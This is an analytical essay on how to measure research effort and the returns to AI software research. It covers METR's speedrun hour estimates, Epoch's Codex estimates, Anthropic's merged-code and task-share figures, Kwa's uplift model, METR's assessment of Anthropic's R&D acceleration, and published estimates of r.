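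The model estimated an average of 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% gain. For the six records in the interviews, its estimates totaled about 90 hours, while contributors remembered 142. METR therefore multiplied all of the model's estimates by 142/90, or 1.58. This gives the total of 1,650 hours, and about 16 hours per 1% gain after record 19.

The correction is very uncertain because it is based on six records. Its 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62 corresponds to a total of about 1,100 to 2,700 hours. Record 46 alone accounts for 33 of the 52 missing hours, because its contributor remembered 40 hours and the model estimated only about 7. Without it, the correction would be about 1.2 and the total about 1,300 hours.

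The total matters more for METR's purpose than for estimating r. METR ran AI agents on the speedrun and estimated the largest budget at which the agents would achieve at least as much as people with the same money. If people need $2,500 for a 1% gain, that budget is about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. It falls to $120 if people need $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

### What the model could not see

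Record 46 changed the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights. The contributor, who was writing a blog post on the subject, read nearly every relevant paper and ran many experiments, but the final patch was small. A language model's estimate of the hours can reflect that ten difficult lines took longer than a thousand routine ones, which a line count can't. But if nobody mentions the failed attempts, the estimate has to rely on a guess at how many there were, so it shares some of the weakness of line counts.

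In an earlier test in February, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long tasks its staff had done with a coding agent would have taken without AI. For one staff member, the number of lines added and deleted each day explained about 46% of the variation in estimated time. The rest of the variation could come from differences in task difficulty, code the person never saved to the project, or code saved on a later day.

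METR also compared that model's estimates with 34 estimates by staff. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and most were too high. In the speedrun, however, the model's estimates were too low. Failed ideas may explain the difference. In February, METR told the model to leave out failed work because it wanted to know how long the successful result would take. In the speedrun, failed ideas took up most of the contributors' time. Estimates from code could therefore miss a growing share of the hours if a project moves from routine engineering towards research.

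METR's instructions may also have influenced its finding that invented ideas took about eight times as long per 1% gain as imported ones, which took about two hours. METR had told the model that ideas classified as invented probably took substantial time.

The interviews don't show such a gap. The three records based on published research took about 17 hours per 1% gain, and the other three took about 13. Only one of the six, record 38, counts as imported, and it took the most hours per 1% gain. Imported ideas may seem to take less work mainly because contributors used the easiest ones early, such as the switch to FlexAttention.

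The 1,650 hours also include time that no person worked. METR's April classification lists four records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and for these the model estimates how long a human engineer would have needed. At the average of about 20 corrected hours per record, they add only about 80 hours. The problem would be much larger in a project where agents do most of the work.

### Three values of r from the same records

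METR's cost curve reaches about $50,000 at record 19, or about 333 hours at $150 an hour. Training time fell by 57% between that record and April 2026. METR doesn't calculate r from these totals, but the slope formula gives a rough value.

1. Training time fell to 43% of its earlier level, so efficiency rose by a factor of 1/0.43 = 2.33. The logarithm of 2.33 is 0.84.
2. Total hours rose from 333 to 1,650, a factor of 4.95. The logarithm is 1.60.
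3. Dividing 0.84 by 1.60 gives an r of 0.53, well below the threshold of 1.

Suppose that people had put another 3,000 hours into the papers and software behind the first 19 records. Total effort would then have risen from 3,333 to 4,650 hours, a factor of 1.40, whose natural logarithm is 0.33. The same gain in efficiency would give an r of 2.5.

METR found that the effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about constant, which puts β near 0. This gives a third answer, that r could be arbitrarily large.

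All three values fit the same totals because those totals only show how much progress each additional hour brought. After record 19, efficiency rose by a factor of e (about 2.72) for every 1,560 hours. But r describes what happens when total effort rises by 1%, and the number of hours in that 1% depends on how much work came before. If total effort is 1,000 hours, a 1% rise is 10 hours. If it is 5,000 hours, a 1% rise is 50 hours, which would bring about five times as much progress. When λ is 1, r at any moment is roughly

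r ≈ (total hours so far) / 1,560

The table shows what different amounts of earlier work imply. The last two columns give the hours that a 1% gain would have taken at the start and end of the period if progress followed an exact power law.

| Uncounted earlier hours | r | Hours per 1% at record 19 | Hours per 1% in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 6 | 31 |
| 660 | 1.0 | 10 | 23 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 13 | 18 |
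| No limit | No limit | 16 | 16 |

The change in the effort needed for a 1% gain could show which row is closest to the truth. With no earlier work, that effort should have grown fivefold, but METR found no clear rise, which counts against an r of 0.53. With 3,000 earlier hours, it would have grown by only about 40%, which would be hard to distinguish from no change in such noisy data. So even if METR's estimates are right, they can't show whether r is 2.5 or far higher.

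The evidence that the hours needed per 1% gain stayed constant comes mostly from the language model. Its estimates varied from record to record but showed no trend over time, even though METR had told it that the code became harder to work with. METR takes the variation as a sign that the model wasn't repeating one number. But the model could distinguish between large and small patches and still miss an increase in failed attempts. The two contributors independently said that the hours per 1% gain had stayed stable. Of the six records they described, the first three took about 20 hours per 1% gain and the last three about 13, though six records are too few to establish a trend.

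Some earlier work clearly belongs in the calculation. Only 660 hours of it, about four months of full-time work for one person, would bring r up to 1. The papers and software libraries behind the first 19 records almost certainly took longer, although they weren't made only for the speedrun.

One way to estimate the missing work is to assume that early improvements took as many hours to invent as later ones. The first 19 records would then have taken about 4,150 hours instead of 333, and r would be about 3. If the early ideas were easier to find, the missing work would be smaller and r would be lower.

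Work that METR missed after record 19 has the opposite effect. If all 500 hours of background thinking took place in that period, the first estimate of r would fall from 0.53 to 0.45.

METR's correction factor doesn't apply to the 3,000 hours of earlier work from outside the project, so it no longer cancels out once an analyst adds them. In that case, r would be about 3.5 at the lower end of METR's interval and 1.8 at the upper end.

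### How fast did hours and stars grow?

Stars and estimated hours can be compared over roughly the same period. In mid-February 2025, when the latest record was number 21, Jordan's repository had 2,272 stars. By about January 2026, it had 4,119 and was gaining about 195 a month. At that pace, it would have had about 4,500 by mid-March.

METR doesn't give a total for these exact dates, so the hours in the next table are estimates based on the assumption that each record after number 19 took the same time. The estimates therefore depend on the number of records.

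| Measure | February 2025 | March 2026 | Growth | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time in minutes | 3.00 | 1.43 | 2.1 times as fast | – |
| Estimated total hours | 375 | 1,540 | 4.1-fold | 0.52 |
| Number of records | 21 | 77 | 3.7-fold | 0.57 |
| Stars | 2,272 | about 4,500 | 2.0-fold | 1.1 |

On a logarithmic scale, stars grew half as fast as the estimated hours. An analyst who used stars would therefore get an r of about 1.1 and might predict accelerating progress, while METR's hours give an r of about 0.5.

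The hours are not necessarily the better measure of growth. If 3,000 earlier hours belong in the total, effort grew only 1.3-fold over this period. Stars would then have grown faster than effort, and the estimate of 1.1 would be too low rather than too high.

The repository keeps the code for past records, so an analyst could add lines of code to this comparison. The program would have to have become about four times as long to match the growth in estimated hours. The analyst could also count every line that contributors changed, including code that later records replaced.

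### Estimating hours when AI writes the code

Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's Codex repository also relies on language models' estimates of the hours an engineer would need without AI. Epoch took the median of three models' estimates for each of 7,524 accepted pull requests. It then divided those hours among the days people worked on each pull request and added them up for 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Days with contributions | Days with at least 12 estimated hours | Days with at least 24 estimated hours |
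|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Each day in the table is one contributor's day, so two people working on the same date count as two days. By spring 2026, about 8% of days contained more work than a person could do in 24 hours without AI. The rise from 2% to 8% over the year is less reliable than it looks, because the 2% represents only two days. But the share was also low in the second half of 2025, at about 1%, when Epoch had 1,000 days of data, so the increase in 2026 is probably real.

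The number of days that exceed 24 hours is less certain. The three models' estimates largely matched on which pull requests took longer, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, fewer days actually exceed 24 hours, though the upward trend remains. Some long days may also result from how Epoch assigns hours to dates. If an engineer works on something for three days but saves it only on the third, all the hours are counted on that day.

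This method avoids some of the errors of a line count. Epoch told the models that renaming something across 500 lines is quick, while changing 60 lines of complicated logic can take a day. It also excluded code that developers had written elsewhere and copied in. But it asked how long the exact change would take to reproduce, so an unnecessarily long solution written by an AI tool can still add hours to the estimate.

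Epoch calls its result an upper bound on the time that AI saves, because engineers without AI would build less or build it differently. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. When AI halves the time per pull request, the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours instead of eight, which suggests a gain of 50%. But the old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of only 33%. The value of the engineer's work rose by somewhere between the two, because the engineer wrote the extra pull requests only once they took less time. Epoch uses its models to estimate the equivalent of the 12 hours.

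The gap between METR's two measures widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, they give gains of 67% and 200%. In an extreme case, AI completes a project that would have taken weeks without it and that nobody would have considered worth the effort. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". They were common in its February sample. For one staff member, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

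The estimate is an upper bound only if the models don't underestimate the hours. Epoch had no reports from contributors to check the estimates against, and it notes that the results of METR's February test don't apply here because METR's model could read the whole conversation with the coding agent. In the speedrun, the model worked mainly from code changes and discussions, and its estimates were too low. Underestimation may be less of a problem for Codex if building a product involves fewer failed ideas than research does.

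Once AI writes much of the code, these estimates no longer show how long people worked. For example, a contributor with 30 estimated hours in a day can't have worked all of them. Counting the days on which people contributed would be a better measure of human effort. The estimated hours could still help measure research effort that includes AI systems' work, since they express that work in the hours an engineer would have needed.

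## What does a rise in merged code say about research speed at an AI company?

Epoch AI could estimate hours for Codex because OpenAI develops that tool in public. AI companies keep most of their other code private, so outsiders depend on the totals companies choose to publish. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code per person for the second quarter of 2026 and a rise of more than 45-fold for the third. To convert these figures into a change in research speed, an analyst has to estimate how much more each researcher achieves, and then how much faster research goes as a result.

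### What Anthropic counted

The eightfold figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They counted lines of code merged per engineer per day. The count stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Anthropic's model Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity, not quality. They still take it as a sign of acceleration, and note that Anthropic doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

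The essay gives two baselines for the same figure, 2021 to 2025 in the introduction and 2024 in the main text. The difference is small. Code per person had reached only 2.5 times its old level by the last quarter of 2025, so including 2025 raises a five-year average by at most 30%.

The 45-fold figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives the fullest wording. The figure compares the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer to the codebase in the three months to September 30, 2026 with the daily average for 2024.

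Although the baseline is therefore clear, the unit is not defined. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic never says whether a "contribution" is a line, a modification or a set of changes. The essay had counted merged lines. It also distinguished code merged to production from a wider total that includes scripts and experimental code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged to production in May, and company leaders put its share of the wider total at 90% or more. If the prospectus uses the wider total, part of the jump from 8 to 45 comes from a change of definition.

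Code per person rose 2.3-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, 1.4-fold the next quarter, and 5.6-fold the quarter after that. Anthropic finished training new internal models over the summer, which might explain the abrupt jump.

Claude's share of the code provides a rough check on the line count. Anthropic credits Claude with more than 90% of contributions in September. If the share were exactly 90% and total code were 45 times the 2024 level, the other 10% would be 4.5 times as much as an engineer wrote in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work probably don't write that much themselves. Either Claude's share was closer to 98%, or the count includes many lines that neither Claude nor a person wrote, such as the auto-generated files that Favaro and Clark mention.

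### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa wrote his July note when only the eightfold figure was public. He wanted to know the researcher uplift, which he defines as the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's total useful output. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher work twice as fast at everything. This is worth more than doubling the number of researchers if they would get in each other's way.

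He starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

output = (code)^β · (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and has nothing to do with the β in the law of motion. Other work includes thinking, writing and running experiments. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work as it was. Output then rises by a factor of

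U = M^β

With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, but he is quite unsure of it. The choice affects U a good deal: U is exactly 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

M is also an average over all contributors, which can hide large differences between them. Suppose nine engineers in ten merge twice as much code as before and the tenth, who runs dozens of agents, merges 62 times as much. The average rise is eightfold, for which the formula gives an uplift of 2.83. Applied to each engineer separately, the formula gives 1.41 for each of the nine and 7.9 for the tenth, an average of 2.06. The more unevenly the extra code is spread, the more a calculation from the average overstates the uplift.

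### Why the answer barely depended on σ

Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between code and other work. The true value could be lower, if extra code is of little use without more thinking and more experiments, or higher, if researchers can solve by coding what they would otherwise have solved some other way. (The 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated is no guide here, because it describes the stages of software production and not coding against research.)

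Kwa therefore repeated the calculation for a range of values. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, then

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

People outside the company know M but not g, so they can solve the two equations for g and U once they choose σ. With β at 0.5, the two ends of Kwa's main range give the following results.

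1. If σ is 2, the equations become U = (g + 1)/2 and M = g²/U. An M of 8 then requires a g of 4.8, which gives a U of 2.91. Researchers now spend 83% of their time coding, because coding has become the most productive thing they can do.
2. If σ is 0.5, an M of 8 requires a g of 23.3, and U is 2.75. Researchers finish their coding so quickly that it takes only 17% of their time, and they spend the rest on work that AI hasn't sped up.

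The uplift hardly differs between these two very different companies. Kwa shows why with an approximation for values of σ near 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ − 1)

Raising σ has two effects. A given speedup becomes more valuable because researchers can move their time to the faster activity, which adds (ln M)²/2. But because they spend more time coding, a smaller speedup is enough to explain the code they produced, which subtracts ln M. These terms cancel when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to this. β multiplies both terms, so the cancellation point doesn't depend on the share of time researchers used to spend coding.

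Kwa also uses M to rule out low values of σ. If σ were 0, so that code and other work were only useful in fixed proportions, no speedup could more than double the amount of code. If σ were 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up 3.5% of researchers' time, which he finds implausible.

### The same calculation at 45

At M = 45, ln M is 3.8, which is far from 2, so the terms no longer cancel. A small change in σ changes U by a percentage about forty times as large as at M = 8. The table applies Kwa's equations to both values of M, with β = 0.5.

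| σ | Time spent coding, M = 8 | U, M = 8 | Time spent coding, M = 45 | U, M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.75 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 32% | 2.80 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.83 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 2.86 | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 83% | 2.91 | 96% | 12.2 |

The highest uplift in the range is 6% above the lowest at M = 8, but more than three times the lowest at M = 45. The larger value of M therefore gives a much less precise estimate of what a researcher achieves, even though it sounds like stronger evidence.

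A record of working time would narrow the range, because each σ implies a different share of the day spent coding. If Anthropic's engineers now code for about a fifth of their time, the uplift is about 5, and if they still code for half of it, it is 6.7. The record would first need a definition of coding, because engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review the work of agents. Whether that time counts as coding could move the answer from one end of the table to the other.

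Kwa's test for implausible values also gets harder to apply. At a σ of 0.5, an engineer would have to produce 550 times as much code per hour of coding as in 2024. That would be absurd for an engineer with one assistant, but it might be plausible for an engineer with a hundred agents running overnight.

### How much of the extra code counts?

All these values assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024, which Kwa thinks is probably false. AI may speed up writing low-stakes code, such as a plotting script, far more than writing code where a mistake could ruin a training run. In one version of his model, the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two kinds, an eightfold rise in total code means that low-stakes code became 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes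 code 2.8 times, which gives an uplift of 2.49. Across the splits he considers plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

Wordiness could lower the uplift estimate further. Dividing the 8-fold rise in merged code by Kwa's rough estimate of wordiness, 1.83, leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that the true discount is much larger. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when merged code was at 2.5 times its old level, and later models don't seem much wordier to him, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 should be real. Even if the first 2.5-fold rise were all padding, the remaining 3.2-fold rise would give an uplift of 1.8 in the simple model. He concedes that wordiness may depend on speed, since people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it and let it bloat.

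Kwa also sees barely useful code at METR, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. He estimates the minimum value of such code from how people choose to spend their time. Most of them are less than 25 times as fast on these tasks with AI, so if they choose the task over an hour of core work, its code must be worth at least 4% as much as the core code they could have written by hand.

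That floor holds only if researchers choose their work well, and they may not. Kwa accepts that AI often makes writing code more fun than it used to be, which could draw researchers away from more useful work. He expects this error to grow as the tools improve.

Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened without AI, which makes it what METR calls a "Cadillac task", so the four-year estimate overstates its value.

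In Kwa's simple model with β at 0.5, the uplift falls below 2 if useful code rose less than fourfold, which would mean that more than half of the eightfold rise was worthless. Kwa considers that unlikely and settles on an uplift of about 2.5. His METR colleague Nate Rush disagrees, arguing that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5-fold and Kwa's argument fails. The formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also objects to concluding so much from one metric at this stage.

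Rush's two discounts together divide the count by three. Dividing 45 by three gives 15, and the uplift would still be 3.9. But the discounts were guesses about code from the spring. If much of the summer's jump came from agents producing near-copies of scripts, or from a new way of counting, a factor of three is far too small.

### Help with work other than code

Kwa's estimates could also be too low, since he assumes that AI doesn't help with the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI made that half 1.3 times as productive, the uplift from an eightfold rise in code would be 3.2 instead of 2.8.

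Anthropic has tested one part of that work, the choice of what to try next. Its staff took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude the session up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that April, did better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who can tell the two situations apart would gain from such advice, but probably not by a large factor.

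In a March 2026 poll, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. This estimate covers their whole job, and it is higher than the uplift of 2.4 that Kwa's simple model gives for that quarter, when code per person was 5.8 times the old level. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat below four. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

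### From faster researchers to faster research

Research at an AI company also needs chips for experiments, so doubling what each researcher achieves doesn't double the speed of research. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R&D speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 · (growth in computing)^0.45

To isolate the contribution of AI tools, he holds computing constant. An uplift of 2.83 then multiplies research speed by 2.83^0.55 = 1.77, and his preferred uplift of 2.5 multiplies it by 1.66. Doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

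This explains how Anthropic could say in April that its acceleration was "well short of" a doubling while Kwa put the uplift of its researchers above 2. They were probably estimating different quantities, but Kwa can't be sure because Anthropic hasn't published its method.

This step uses another Cobb-Douglas function, and the same doubt about substitution applies. If researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on, an extra idea adds less to research speed than the exponent of 0.55 implies. The agents also need chips. If running them took a quarter of the computing power that used to go to experiments, research speed would be 1.56 times the old level instead of 1.77.

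AI agents probably account for a noticeable share of research effort at Anthropic. At the prices it charges customers, the company's own use of Claude has cost more than its monthly payroll (excluding stock) since April 2026, and that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard. Code per engineer grew only about eightfold from the first quarter to the third. Much of the agents' work therefore produces little code, since they also run experiments, prepare training data and test models. An analyst who includes AI labour in research effort would miss most of that growth by counting code.

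When M is 45, the formula gives a research speed of 2.0 if σ is 0.5, 2.8 if σ is 1, and 4.0 if σ is 2. All three speeds meet Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, provided the extra code is as useful as the old code.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides evidence that doesn't depend on code. METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

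Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

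Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other factors probably helped in late 2025. It is confident that training runs did not start to grow faster.

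We can compare Kwa's method with this result by applying the method to each quarter since October 2025, with σ = 1, β = 0.5 and no discount for wordy or useless code.

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher uplift | R&D speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| April–June 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 45 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

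The average research speed over the year is 1.9, the same as METR's estimate, but this match means little. If code per person had kept growing at the spring's rate and reached only 11 in the third quarter, the average would be 1.7, which is also within METR's interval. An analyst therefore can't use the index to determine whether the 45-fold figure reflects real work.

The two numbers also measure slightly different things. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computation, and METR found no change in how fast that computation grew. If half of the earlier progress came from bigger training runs and that half continued at the same pace, the other half would have had to go 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. The acceleration in research would then be larger than the index suggests, and larger than the average from code. There is also a delay,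 since an idea from September may not show up in a finished model until the winter.

Staff gave METR much higher numbers. Those using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the figure to informal Slack polls and interviews. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold uplift across the company would make research 3.9 times as fast, about twice the rate in the index. People may overestimate their gains, as METR's own trial participants did in 2025, or average only over the tasks on which they use AI. The newest model had also been in use too briefly to affect much of the year's progress.

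Outsiders can check little of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates, and that METR's team had some internal disagreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

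thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The recent internal models rule out that argument. Including them raised an estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

A small error in these estimates has practical consequences, because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning sign. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),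 METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither a count of code nor the capability index is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Most of the code, but no faster at Google DeepMind

Google's experience shows why the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to research speed. At Google, that share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and then 75%, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing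 and organisational investment.

AI's share of the code doesn't show whether the total grew. If people at Google wrote as much as ever and AI added three lines for each of theirs, total code quadrupled, and Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 2. If AI only typed what people would have typed themselves, total code stayed the same. Those people may have saved time, but M would be 1 and the formula would give no uplift. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, so most changes still took somebody's time.

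In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His statement and the earlier one can both be true, though this may be a reversal, since the newest models could have changed the pace of progress within weeks. In the law of motion, if ideas get harder to find, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. AI could have supplied part of that rise and kept the index on its earlier trend. A steady index shows that progress didn't accelerate, but not how much slower it would have been without AI.

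Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast, but by the same reasoning, its research effort must have grown more than 1.9-fold if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

### Counting tasks instead of lines

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure AI's part in its research by the work AI does rather than the code it writes. It found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in January, and collaborates on about 90%. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also counted more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so there were more than five agents per employee.

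Wordy code has little effect on a measure of how much research work Claude leads, because a task counts once whether it takes ten lines or a thousand. The measure also covers experiments that leave no code in the shared repository, and it can be converted into a speedup. If Claude led tasks that used to take up 26% of researchers' time, and needed no help with them, researchers could spend all their time on the other 74% and finish everything about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with the tasks it doesn't lead would add to that speedup.

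New tasks can raise the share of tasks Claude leads without speeding up existing work. If a team works on 20 projects and then has Claude start seven more that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, Claude leads 7 of 27, or 26%, but the original 20 proceed exactly as before. Barely useful work inflates a count of tasks just as it inflates a count of lines. Someone also has to judge whether Claude led each task or collaborated on it, and that judgment is easier to shift than a line count. Anthropic could limit the inflation from new tasks by listing tasks from before 2025, weighting each by the hours it used to take, and reporting how many of those hours people still spend.

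## How much do takeoff estimates depend on the measure of effort?

Published estimates of r for software range from about 0.3 to 4. At the low end, AI research would stall soon after automation, and at the high end it would accelerate steeply. Some of this spread comes from what analysts counted as research effort, and the rest from how they measured software efficiency, how they fitted the law of motion, and whether they allowed for a fixed supply of computing power.

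### What each estimate counts as effort

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. For the chess engine Stockfish, they had 255 measurements of efficiency and got an r of 0.825. For the other four, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

GATE, a 2025 model of how AI automation could affect the economy, condenses these results into a single r of about 1.25 when effort is measured as research labour. GATE also assumes by default that a 1% rise in spending buys only 0.35% more research labour, so the same evidence implies an r of 0.44 when effort is measured as spending.

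Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers in three fields of AI, and separately by combining OpenAI's staff and computing. A commenter on Kwa's speedrun plots also used data from OpenAI, where headcount had grown 2.3-fold a year and computing for experiments 3.7-fold. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, r is 2.76 if effort is measured by staff alone and 1.76 if it is measured by computing alone.

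| Area | Effort counted | r | Main omission | Likely error in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | Outside research on neural networks | Too high |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | Growth in computing | Too high |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | Growth in computing | Too high |
| Solvers for logical formulas | Authors of papers | 3.54 | Faster computers for testing | Too high |
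| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | Faster computers for testing | Too high |
| Three fields of AI | Papers | 1.2–1.9 | Growth in computing, ideas from other fields | Probably too high |
| OpenAI | Staff | 2.76 | Growth in computing | Too high |
| OpenAI | Computing for experiments | 1.76 | Staff, who grew more slowly | Too low |
| OpenAI | Staff and computing | 0.96 | Universities, which probably grew more slowly | Too low |

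None of these counts adjusts for skill, so an influx of beginners would make the estimate of r too low. Counting papers instead of authors helps a little, because productive researchers publish more.

The chess estimate leaves out research on neural networks, which clearly mattered. Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers adopted a neural network for judging positions. Research on neural networks grew much faster than the number of tests, which grew by 23% a year.

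In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, and the figures imply that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. The forecast would change if r fell below 1, which would require true effort to have grown more than 2.5-fold a year. An error in counting people is unlikely to be that large, but including computing power in the measure of effort could raise its growth above that rate.

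The estimates are too uncertain to show that the measure of effort causes the differences between fields. The 90% interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and from 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning. The highest estimate, 3.54 for logical solvers, rests on the weakest efficiency data. Erdil and colleagues derived that data by combining a statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in power every two years.

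The estimates also depend on how r is calculated. Chess has the lowest r in the table, but simply dividing growth rates would give it an r of 2.4, well above computer vision.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares estimates of r that differ only in how they count people. For the median type of algorithm, efficiency on large problems rose by 28% a year. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States rose 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in efficiency by the logarithm of the growth in each count gives an r of 4.4 with jobs, 3.4 with bachelor's degrees and 3.6 with master's degrees. All three estimates are far above 1, though none of the counts closely matches the number of people who design algorithms.

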